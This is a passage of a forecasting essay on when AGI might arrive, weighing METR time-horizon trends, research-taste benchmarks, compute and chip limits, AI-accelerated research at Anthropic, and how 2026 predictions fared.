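Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same rules, without AI help in designing the experiments, and used the best attempt on each problem as the baseline. If a model needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the best expert attempt 40, its compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. For the leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (interval 1.7 to 5.0).

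This impressive result is hard to reconcile with the view that AI has only got better at writing code. But the pace depends on which result one plots. If we compare only the quality of the model's final answer with the expert's, and ignore how much computing the model used, the doubling time is 14.6 months over the whole period, with no acceleration. Both figures can be right, because scores in this kind of work usually rise quickly at first and then flatten, so a model that is only a little better can reach the expert's final score much sooner. A forecaster who thinks AGI requires *better* research than people do, rather than the same research done with fewer experiments, should use the slower figure.

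The choice of trend matters a great deal. Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, an exercise they call naive. The model's median date for artificial superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Its probability of a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in AI's research taste lead to further improvements without needing more chips, rose from 51% to 88%.

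TasteVal also doesn't cover the hardest part of research. The models didn't choose the problems, which Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made easy to verify, with quick feedback. This probably explains much of the contrast with Epoch AI's test. On TasteVal, a model gets a score after every submission and competes with an expert who has the same few days, whereas in Epoch AI's test it had to match an idea that had already proved valuable. Together, the results suggest that models have become very good at choosing the next experiment when they get numerical feedback, but are still poor at finding the kind of idea that people publish.

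In mathematics, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, the field's most famous open problem, in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Further AI proofs have followed, some from Google.

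Ten years ago, almost anyone would have put this proof near the end of a list of things AI could do only once it was generally intelligent. People used to say the same about chess, and in both chess and mathematics a computer can check whether an attempt has succeeded. Before the proof, Cooper and colleagues even gave the truth of the Riemann hypothesis as a standard example of a question that is *not* conceptual in their sense. The proof is therefore very strong evidence about AI's progress on verifiable questions and weaker evidence about its progress on conceptual ones.

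Dismissing this result as another narrow success like chess would be a mistake, because solving a problem that had resisted mathematicians since 1859 took many good choices about which intermediate results to try to prove. A proof checker can confirm a finished step, but it can't identify which results are worth pursuing. Some of the judgment that sceptics thought would stay out of reach has evidently developed through training on checkable problems. It remains unclear how much of that judgment carries over to problems without a checker.

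### Does AGI need a new paradigm?

A more fundamental doubt is that the present approach may never produce some of the abilities AGI requires, however fast it advances. AGI would then need a new paradigm, meaning a change in how AI systems learn or are built rather than a larger or better-trained version of current systems, and today's trends would stop short of it.

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2026 against taking comfort from this. Companies put most of their effort into scaling because it works. If it stopped working, they could all at once move their money and researchers to the search for a new paradigm, and they would probably find one if it exists. The long waits between past breakthroughs, when AI was a small academic field, would be a poor guide to how long the next one takes.

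The history of reasoning models supports him to some extent. In 2023, *The AI Progress Paradox* predicted that straightforward scaling of language models would not produce anything like AGI, and its sequel noted that sustaining a long chain of reasoning had required a new training approach, which OpenAI introduced with o1. But that approach arrived within about 18 months of GPT-4, and on most graphs it appears as a bend or a small jump in a line that kept going up. A trend fitted to a whole industry's results already includes the effects of some of its discoveries, so the need for another discovery doesn't necessarily mean the trend will end.

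The usual reply is that models still lack particular abilities, which show little sign of emerging. Continual learning is the most common example. A person who starts a new job gets better at it for years, but developers fix a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, before releasing it. After that, the model can only consult notes or its current input. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that a system trained to imitate people can't acquire real continual learning by imitation. If he is right, more imitation training won't help, and nobody can say how long another approach will take. His argument doesn't cover whether developers could turn the later stages of training into a real continual learner, although he doubts that they could.

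The gap may also have a commercial explanation. Companies release a new model every few months. A customer whose copy had learned on the job would need a separate version of the model, and the learning would have to start again with each upgrade. Developers may therefore have had little reason to solve the problem so far, but they would have more if progress from scaling slowed. This fits Alexander's argument well, but it is a guess about what companies would achieve if they tried harder.

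Data efficiency is closely related, because continual learning would be of little use to an AI that needed far more examples than a person does. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for playing the video game StarCraft II, learned first from 971,000 human games. At ten minutes a game, that is about 18 years of continuous play, far more practice than any professional player has had. If a new employee needs to see a task five or ten times, an AI that learns a hundred times more slowly needs 500 to 1,000 demonstrations, more than most managers would be willing to give.

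AlphaStar is an old example, and today's language models can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. But a time horizon doesn't measure how much data a model needs to learn a task. METR records whether a model completes a task, so a model that needed a million similar problems in training gets the same credit as one that needed ten. A forecaster therefore can't infer from a rising horizon that data efficiency is improving.

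Nobody can settle this dispute yet, but a forecaster can work out how much it matters. Let *q* be the probability that AGI needs a new paradigm, and *r* the chance of finding one in any given year. After *n* years, the probability that the lack of a paradigm is no longer an obstacle is:

1 − *q* × (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If the two questions are independent, multiplying a forecast that ignores paradigms by this number corrects it. The table uses *q* = 50% and counts from the end of 2026.

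| Chance of finding it each year | Multiplier for 2030 | Multiplier for 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 1.00 |

In the middle row, a 40% chance of AGI by 2030 drops to about 27%, while a forecast for 2050 hardly changes. The disagreement about paradigms therefore mostly affects forecasts for the next few years, except for people who think the annual chance of finding a new paradigm is very low, perhaps because they believe we don't yet understand the basic science. For the end of 2026 the multiplier is 0.5, because nobody will find a new paradigm and build a system on it in the next few weeks. Alexander argues, in effect, that the annual chance would rise towards the bottom row just when scaling failed. The table is slightly too optimistic throughout because it leaves out the time between finding the paradigm and building AGI with it.

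### Finding the slowest ability

The first practical step is to write a dated list of the abilities that AGI requires and current systems lack. The list should come first because people see a task differently once AI has solved it. Before GPT-4, most people would have said that a top mark in the advanced high school biology exam required substantial reasoning. Afterwards, it seemed that enormous knowledge and shallow reasoning were enough. That may well have been correct, but a forecaster who revises the list after every success can never be proved wrong. Forecasters can just as easily make the opposite error of dropping whatever AI still can't do from the definition of AGI.

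The list should name abilities and not only tasks. In 2024, Second Thoughts listed tasks nobody could hand to an AI, including running a class of third-graders, writing a tightly plotted novel and troubleshooting an underperforming team. A reader replied that the obstacle in several of these was access. If you gave the AI the team's emails and chat history, it might troubleshoot quite well. Where access is the obstacle, granting it may suddenly make the task possible without any advance in AI.

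The next step is to plot each ability separately, on whatever measure exists. In late 2026, the result looks something like this:

| Ability | Best available measure | Recent movement |
|---|---|---|
| Long, verifiable software tasks | METR's time horizon | Doubles every 3.6 months |
| Choosing experiments efficiently | TasteVal, computing needed | Doubles every 3.0 months |
| Getting better research results | TasteVal, final score | Doubles every 14.6 months |
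| Judging conceptual arguments | Error compared with chance | 12% below chance in early 2024, 54% in August 2025 |
| Designing useful evaluations | METR staff's ratings | "Clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" in a year |
| Inventing training methods | Epoch AI's test | One measurement, no trend |
| Learning on the job | No agreed measure | Unknown |

The evidence gets weaker from the top of the table to the bottom. The abilities with precise doubling times are the ones a computer can score, which are also the ones companies can train. A forecaster who uses only the rows with good data will therefore select the fastest-improving abilities and get the earliest date.

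The last step is to check whether the weakest ability is improving. If it is, its own slope and threshold should set the date, even if it improves more slowly than the others. Designing evaluations looks like such a case, since going from clearly below the bar to just above it in one year is real progress on a task that is hard to score automatically. If an ability has stayed flat through several generations of models that improved greatly at everything else, the other trends give almost no information about when it will reach its threshold, and the forecaster has to fall back on something like the paradigm calculation above.

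Nobody yet knows which of these applies to learning on the job. To find out, researchers could give successive models the same unfamiliar job for a month and record how much each one improves, rather than how good it is on the first day. Until somebody does this regularly, forecasters could reasonably give the ability a wide range of arrival dates, including early ones. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their update that capabilities are "getting harder to measure", and one of them, Matt Putz, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

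## Judging how long the trend will last

The doubling can't continue forever, so a forecaster has to judge whether it will last until the line reaches the threshold for AGI. From METR's latest time horizon of about 40 hours, a threshold of one working month is only two doublings away, while a threshold of 100 working years is twelve.

### Why early data cannot show the ceiling

The standard model of growth that runs into a limit is the logistic curve, the same S-shape that METR fits to success rates, but plotted against time:

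*h* = *K* / (1 + *A* × 2^(−*t*/*D*))

*K* is the ceiling, *D* is the doubling time at the start, and *A* sets the starting value. While *h* is far below *K*, the curve is almost exactly an exponential that doubles every *D* months. Its growth rate is the original rate multiplied by 1 − *h*/*K*. If the doubling time starts at four months, it lengthens to only about 4.4 months at a tenth of the ceiling and to eight months at half the ceiling.

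The table shows a time horizon that starts at one hour and at first doubles every four months.

| Month | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 24 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 32 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 40 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

For the first 16 months, the curves differ by at most 15%. METR's estimate for a single model can easily be wrong by a factor of two, so nobody could tell the curves apart. Even in month 24, the lowest curve is less than one doubling below the exponential, although it is nearing its midpoint and will never reach a working month. The curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours reaches a working month only about a month later than the exponential.

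A straight line on a logarithmic graph is no evidence for or against a coming plateau. Early data fit a logistic curve with almost any ceiling well above the latest point, so a published estimate of the ceiling mostly reflects noise in the data for the last few models.

Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, grants that "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" (S-curves) is technically true, but objects that people use it to dismiss a forecast without saying when the curve will flatten. Random Chaos' *Why 'all exponentials become sigmoids' is a weak argument against AI scaling* summarises his examples of people who predicted too early that a trend would change. The UN kept projecting that birth rates would stop falling, but they kept falling. Official forecasts underestimated solar power year after year. A Wharton paper fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons just before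 the next model came out.

Alexander chose these cases to make his point, and other trends did stop. The speed record for crewed jet aircraft rose for decades and has stood since 1976. But somebody who cited the slogan in 1950 would have predicted the plateau correctly but about 25 years too early. To change a forecast, a sceptic has to name a limit and estimate when the trend will reach it.

### What a trend's age can show

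Alexander also proposes a default for trends whose limits we don't understand, which is to expect them to last about as long again as they have lasted already. The reasoning is that we have no cause to think we are looking at a special moment in the trend's life. If every moment is equally likely, a trend that has lasted *T* years has this chance of lasting at least *n* more:

P = *T* / (*T* + *n*)

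The time-horizon trend is nearly eight years old, so the formula gives it a 67% chance of lasting another four years and a 25% chance of lasting another 24, to the end of 2050. The faster pace is only about three years old, so its chances are 43% and 11%. The same graph can therefore give quite different answers, depending on which trend the forecaster thinks is continuing.

The formula also assumes that we are equally likely to look at any point in the trend, which is doubtful. People tend to notice a trend once it has become large, so more of them are watching near the end than near the beginning. The formula also fails for anything with a typical lifespan, such as a 100-year-old person, who will not live to 200.

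Spending is a good test because we do know something about its limits. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. Based on age alone, a three-year-old trend gets a 43% chance of lasting four more years. But four more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic's bill to about $10 trillion a year, nearly a tenth of what the world now produces, and hardly anyone would give that a 43% chance.

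A trend's age is a reasonable starting point for estimating how long it will last only if we know nothing about its causes. We know a fair amount about the causes of AI progress, and we can roughly estimate when several of them will reach their limits.

### What drives the line

Most of the growth rates and limits in this table come from 80,000 Hours, and the spending rates are You's.

| Driver | Recent growth | Nearest limit |
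|---|---|---|
| Computing for training and running AI | About 3× a year | Supply of chips, after 2028 |
| Spending on computing | 4× a year at Anthropic, 3× at OpenAI | The next hundredfold scale-up after 2028 would cost trillions of dollars |
| Share of the most advanced chip production | Already about half goes to AI | One more doubling |
| Electricity | On course for 4% or more of US supply by 2028 | Another tenfold increase would need 40% |
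| Algorithms | Same performance for a tenth of the computing every two years | Supply of researchers, early 2030s |
| Reinforcement learning | From a tiny share of training compute in 2024 to most of it | Total training compute, already reached |
| Computation at the time of use | o1 could usefully think about 100 times longer than GPT-4o | Cost per task |

Chips look like the hardest limit. Taiwan's TSMC makes all the leading AI chips. The supply of AI chips has grown much faster than chip production as a whole because they took over capacity that used to serve mobile phones, which can happen only once. After that, supply can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories, and those factories need lithography machines from a single company, ASML. 80,000 Hours thinks ASML might support only 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. If each chip also improved by 30% a year, computing power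 would grow by 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56). A ninefold increase would then take about five years, compared with two at today's pace.

More spending could loosen this limit. TSMC has invested $150 billion over the last five years, which is small compared with trillions of dollars in AI revenue. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price to get more of it. But chip factories and power plants take years to build, so even very rich customers would probably face a slower period first.

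Whether the money arrives depends on revenue. 80,000 Hours puts frontier AI revenue at about $100 billion a year, after growth of 3× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and an annual rate of 5.5× in the first nine months of 2026. This acceleration is less impressive than it looks, because the combined rate can rise without either OpenAI or Anthropic growing faster. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3–4× a year and Anthropic's 10×, so the combined rate moves towards 10× as Anthropic's share rises. It would fall back if Anthropic, now much larger, could not keep up its old pace.

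Algorithms get better because more people work on them. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and 3,000 in March 2025. Each discovery makes the next one harder to find, so the workforce has to keep multiplying to sustain a steady pace. 80,000 Hours expects workforce growth to slow in the early 2030s unless AI can replace researchers by then. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas, so a shortage of chips would slow improvements in algorithms as well.

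A list like this can make the end seem nearer than it is, because it includes only the drivers people have already found. When gains from pretraining seemed to be running out in 2024, reasoning models became the next driver. 80,000 Hours counts a new driver every year or two, and thinks this happens because researchers look for one when returns on the old one fall. Several S-curves, each starting as the last one flattens, can add up to a straight line. But the search has relied on rapid growth in chips and researchers. The record since 2019 is therefore good evidence that new drivers will turn up until about 2028, and much weaker evidence for the 2030s.

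### Was reinforcement learning a one-off boost?

The faster pace since 2024 might end sooner than any of these limits suggest. Suppose reinforcement learning used 1% of training compute at the start of 2024 and 50% two years later, while total training compute tripled each year. Compute for reinforcement learning would then have grown 450-fold in two years, or about 21-fold a year. After that, its share could at most double, so its growth would eventually have to slow to that of the total, which is threefold a year.

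On this view, the line steepened while reinforcement learning caught up with pretraining, and it should return to its old slope now that the catching up is done. The boost would not disappear, though. A horizon that doubles every four months for two and a half years gains 7.5 doublings, compared with 4.3 at the seven-month pace. The extra 3.2 doublings amount to a lead of almost two years over the old trend, but they are not evidence about the slope afterwards.

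In January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* used this argument to predict that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing. Reinforcement learning has since come to use most training compute, but the predicted slowdown has not shown up so far. METR's November estimate of the doubling time was still 3.6 months.

The slowdown could still come. Models take months to train and release, and a slope fitted to several years of data reacts slowly to a change in the last few months. Another source of progress, such as help from AI itself, may also have replaced the boost just as it faded. The seven-month pace is still possible for 2027 and later, but it deserves less weight than it did in January.

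### Is the progress too expensive to continue?

Developers can also raise scores by letting a model compute for longer on each task. If that explained most of the recent gains, the trend would end when the AI cost more than the people it was meant to replace.

Whether an AI stays cheaper than a person depends on how fast its cost per task rises compared with its horizon, since people also charge more for longer tasks. Suppose an AI costs a tenth as much as a person on tasks at its horizon, and the horizon doubles every four months. If the AI's cost per task doubles every six months, then after two years the tasks are 64 times as long and the AI's cost is 16 times as high, so it costs only 2.5% as much as a person. If its cost doubles every three months, it costs 40% as much as a person after two years and more than a person after 40 months.

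Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* considers the cost of running models on METR's tasks, and its conclusion is a reason to expect the time-horizon trend to last. A reader suggested the same test as above, comparing the doubling time of costs with that of horizons. Redwood's conclusion doesn't cover every headline result, though. According to 80,000 Hours, AI systems generated more than 100 billion tokens to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Such results may run ahead of the trend because somebody paid for an enormous amount of computation, so a forecaster shouldn't fit a trend line to them.

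### AI that speeds up AI research

All the limits so far would flatten the line. It could also steepen, because better AI does more of the work of AI research, which produces better AI sooner. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported a first public figure for AI's role in this work in September.

METR's November assessment is the best evidence on whether the process has begun. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free tokens but did not pay it.

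The headline estimate, about twice the historical rate with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, covers only well-specified tasks. Scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. One explanation METR offered is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change.

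METR's view of what is causing the acceleration bears on how long the trend will last. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. If the overall pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

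Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted evidence, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

Anthropic's statements show how much a company's omissions can matter. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had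 already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public wording was defensible, but it would have led a reader to picture a figure well below two.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality. Even if every line were as good as before, most of the gain would not carry over to the next model's capability.

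The first loss occurs because researchers do more than write code. If coding takes half of their time and becomes ten times as fast, the same work takes 55% of the original time (0.5 + 0.05), a speed-up of only 1.8 times. Kwa (2026) nevertheless argued from the eightfold figure that coding agents alone made researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive. Suppose that each piece of research needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding were instant, researchers who spent all their time on the other work could only double the amount they did, so they could use only twice as much code. If they merged eight times as much and it was useful, they must have found ways to substitute code for other work, for example by running many experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him, and his argument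 depends on the assumption about the code's quality.

The second loss comes from experiments, because an idea is of little use until it is tested, and testing needs chips. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally. In that model, the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so four times the labour doubles the pace.

AI researchers do not speed up the growth of training compute. If algorithms and training compute each contribute about threefold a year, the overall speedup is the average of their two speedups. Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress while training compute grows as before therefore only doubles the overall pace.

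The table applies these steps to two figures. The first column starts from eight times the code. If code and other work are equally important and partly interchangeable, that gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research output. The second column starts from informal reports, cited by Cotra, in which Anthropic staff say internal models now make them about twelve times as productive.

| | From code merged, spring 2026 | From staff reports, autumn 2026 |
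|---|---|---|
| Code | 8 | – |
| Researchers' output | 2.8 | 12 |
| Pace of algorithmic progress | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| Overall progress | 1.3 | 2.2 |

These results are at the bottom of METR's range and just above its central estimate. The match is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because people find it hard to judge how long their work would have taken without help, and the square root is a guess.

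By the same reasoning, AI must make researchers about nine times as productive to double the pace of overall progress. Cotra puts the figure nearer ten, because faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries faster. The help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, and grow faster still to speed progress up further.

So with this feedback, progress could speed up or slow down. If the next step in capability takes a year and each later step takes 20% less time than the one before, five steps take 40 months instead of 60, and any number of steps would fit into five years. If ideas get harder so quickly that each step instead takes 10% longer than the one before, five steps take 73 months. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth, and one year of data from one company isn't enough to tell. Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, reaches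 superintelligence within a year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's 80% figure. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company whose researchers produce more ideas will also want more compute to test them. Tadepalli uses a model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI multiplies labour by some factor and the company multiplies its research compute by the same factor to match, AI accounts for 55% of the combined effect. Splitting METR's 80% in this proportion attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute.

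The calculation assumes that Anthropic could get the extra chips without paying steeply for them or taking too many from its customers, so it may overstate computing's contribution. One could also reply that AI caused the whole effect, since nobody would have bought the chips without it. But Tadepalli's point is important for judging how long the trend will last, because if the feedback needs ever more experiments, the chip shortage that slows everything else will slow the feedback too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking both how much of the research AI performs and how companies allocate their computing. Several years of those figures would help a lot in settling the dispute.

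### By the early 2030s, or much later

Together, the limits and the feedback suggest that progress will continue or accelerate if AI becomes good enough to pay for its own growth and replace scarce researchers before growth in the inputs slows. Otherwise, progress will slow and the chance of AGI in any given year will fall. 80,000 Hours expects this to be decided between about 2028 and 2032.

A slowdown delays distant thresholds far more than near ones. The next table shows how the dates calculated earlier from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 change if the pace drops to a third of its previous rate at the end of 2029. That is roughly the slowdown 80,000 Hours expects if growth in computing and the workforce both slow sharply.

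| Threshold | Months per doubling | If the trend holds | With the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 3.6 | July 2027 | July 2027 |
| One year | 3.6 | July 2028 | July 2028 |
| One year | 7 | March 2030 | August 2030 |
| 100 years | 3.6 | July 2030 | Autumn 2031 |
| 100 years | 7 | January 2034 | Early 2042 |

The two paces reach the 100-year threshold three and a half years apart if progress doesn't slow, and more than ten years apart if it does. A forecaster who is unsure of the pace or the threshold should therefore use a distribution that peaks in the next several years and has a long tail, a shape that a median can hide.

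However, it is easy to exaggerate how much later AGI would arrive, because progress would slow without stopping. If computing grew by only 50% a year from 2030 to 2050, it would still increase more than 3,000-fold, as much as it would in seven years at today's pace. 80,000 Hours gives roughly 30% to a middle scenario in which progress slows but transformative AI still arrives before 2036.

In an essay for Epoch AI on multi-decade timelines, Ege Erdil made what 80,000 Hours considers probably the most influential case against near-term AGI. He uses the dot-com boom and bust to warn against extending a trend without explaining what keeps it going. He also doubts that AI could set off runaway progress through software research alone, because researchers need experiments and data as well as ideas. If he is right, AI can improve only about as fast as the economy can build chips and put AI to work,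 which takes decades.

Events since then have weakened part of Erdil's case. Anthropic's acceleration suggests that AI can speed up research a good deal before it has spread through the economy. AI revenue, which is closer than benchmarks to the kind of evidence Erdil wanted, has also grown very fast. 80,000 Hours calculates that it would reach $10 trillion a year around 2030 if it kept more than tripling. But this projection isn't independent evidence for early AGI, because customers would pay that much only if AI were already doing a large share of the world's office work, which is most of what the projection is meant to show. Tadepalli's figures are also still consistent with Erdil's argument about experiments. His case now looks less convincing as a prediction that nothing dramatic will happen by 2030, but still quite strong as an account of what follows if AI has not replaced researchers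 by then.

People could also slow AI progress on purpose. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei called on the industry in September to slow the pace at which it improves its models, while METR was still inside his company measuring how much that pace had risen. A graph of past capabilities can't show whether companies or governments will agree to slow down. A war over Taiwan or a financial crisis could cut investment just as abruptly. Forecasters should give such events their own probability, because a somewhat longer doubling time poorly describes a trend that continues at full speed and then stops for several years.

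## Setting a probability for the next few years, and scoring the forecasts for 2026

A crossing date depends on three uncertain numbers: the current level, the doubling time and the threshold. A forecaster who gives each a range gets a spread of crossing dates and can calculate the chance of a crossing by any given day. The forecaster then multiplies that chance by the probability that a system past the threshold is AGI.

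### The end of 2026, seen from February

In February 2026, METR's newest horizon was 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, and nearly 11 months of the year remained. Doubling every 3.6 months would raise the horizon to about 100 hours by the end of December. Doubling every seven months, the pace Kwa and colleagues found in 2025, would raise it to 36 hours. Both are less than a working month of 167 hours. The 3.6-month figure, about 110 days, dates from November, but METR's January estimates of 89 and 131 days were already on either side of it.

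However, METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and that can reverse the answer.

| True horizon in February | December, if it doubles every 3.6 months | December, if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 44 hours | 16 hours |
| 12 hours | 100 hours | 36 hours |
| 66 hours | 550 hours | 196 hours |

Over so short a period, the starting level mattered more than the pace that people were arguing about. A forecast that starts at the top of the interval passes a working month even at the slow pace, while one that starts at the bottom gets only about a quarter of the way there at the fast pace.

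A probability is easier to calculate when every quantity is measured in doublings, because the errors then add. The spread of each quantity can be given as a standard deviation, with about 95% of outcomes within two standard deviations of the middle.

1. **Level.** Twelve hours is 3.58 doublings above one hour. The 95% interval is 3.6 doublings wide, so the standard deviation is about 0.93.
2. **Pace.** A doubling time of 4.5 months, between the two rates, gives 2.44 doublings in 11 months. A standard deviation of 0.6 covers doubling times from about three to nine months.
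3. **Sum.** The middle forecast is 6.03 doublings, or 65 hours. The combined standard deviation is √(0.93² + 0.6²), or 1.11.
4. **Threshold.** A working month is 7.38 doublings above one hour. That is 1.22 standard deviations above the middle forecast, and a normal (bell-shaped) distribution has 11% of its outcomes beyond that point.

The 11% estimate is fairly uncertain. METR's interval extends further up than down, and using the width of its upper half raises the chance to about 16%. METR's March note on modelling choices suggests a lower chance, since most of the reasonable alternatives METR tried reduced the newest 50% horizons. Correcting for noise in the human times alone could cut those horizons by roughly 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no cut to 60%. The chance of reaching a working month drops to 3% if the forecast starts from the 7 hours 11 minutes that Opus 4.6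 scored on private tasks.

### From a crossing to AGI

A working month is only one candidate for the threshold. A forecaster might put 15% on a threshold of 80 hours, 25% on a month, 35% on a year and 25% on 100 working years, though these weights are a judgement and readers can substitute their own. The chance of passing each threshold by the end of 2026 was about 40% for 80 hours, 11% for a month and practically nil for a year or more. The weighted chance of crossing the threshold was therefore 0.15 × 40% + 0.25 × 11%, or about 9%.

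The remaining factor is the chance that a system that exceeds the required time horizon on software tasks can also do the rest of cognitive work. METR's January note reports that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a system with a 167-hour horizon on code would have a horizon of about two to four hours in programs with windows and menus. METR also warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most jobs.

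The weights already reflect some of this doubt, because the main reason to choose a 100-year threshold is that the test tasks are too tidy. The last factor should therefore cover only what a higher threshold wouldn't fix, such as an inability to learn on the job. For 2026, 20% seems generous, and multiplying it by 9% gives a little under 2%. Someone who fully trusted the trend in February still had good reason to bet heavily against AGI by the end of the year.

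The next table repeats the exercise, starting from a 40-hour horizon in late November 2026. It assumes that the horizon doubles every four months, with a standard deviation of one doubling for the starting level and about 25% for the pace of doubling.

| By the end of | Past 80 hours | Past a month | Past a year | Past 100 years | Weighted chance of crossing | Chance that it means AGI | Chance of AGI |
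|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 96% | 83% | 3% | 0% | 36% | 20% | 7% |
| 2028 | 100% | 99% | 63% | 0% | 62% | 30% | 19% |
| 2030 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 50% | 87% | 45% | 39% |

The second-to-last column rises because slower abilities have more time to catch up. This factor has the least evidence behind it and matters most, though people spend far more effort on estimating the slope. Using a doubling time of 3.6 months instead of four raises the weighted chance of a crossing by the end of 2027 only from 36% to 39%, while doubling this factor doubles the final probability.

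The calculation leaves out two things that could change it a great deal. AI could speed up AI research enough to steepen the line, or companies and governments could agree to slow down.

### How the horizon forecasts did

Cotra published a forecast of this kind in January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She put her median higher, at 24 hours, because the pace might have risen, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. METR staff gave similar answers in an informal poll. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32.

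By March, she thought her January forecast had been much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had already reached a time horizon of 12 hours. METR's suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. She now guessed the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

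The latest reported value, about a working week, is at the edge of Cotra's January range and less than half of her March guess. She was right that January's median was too low, but she seems to have overcorrected after one impressive model. This verdict is provisional because METR warned on its graph in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November value comes from a different set of tasks, so nobody can score these forecasts on exactly the measure she had in mind.

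Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts show the same pattern over a longer period. In August 2025, he wrote that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by then, but GPT-5 had reached only a little over two hours. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days, which would give a two-week horizon around the start of 2028. The eight-hour horizon arrived six months after he wrote this, and the two-week horizon is now expected between March and June 2027. Both forecasters adjusted towards the most recent data, which turned out to reflect unusually slow or fast progress.

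Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in September 2025 that models would be able to work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. At 50% success on METR's tasks, his prediction came true four months early. At 80% success, which is closer to what an employer would want, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of only a little over an hour, and later models had probably not reached eight hours by the summer.

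### How the AGI forecasts did

Forecasts of AGI itself have done much worse. The blogger jessicata, who collects and grades AI predictions every year, found that most predictions about 2025 overestimated progress. She says this is partly a selection effect, because people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from it.

In 2024, Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which jessicata grades as mostly false. In 2025, he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year, and if not, "next year for sure". By that definition, it has not arrived if people are still better at even one task, and in METR's November tests models still rated philosophical arguments worse than people did.

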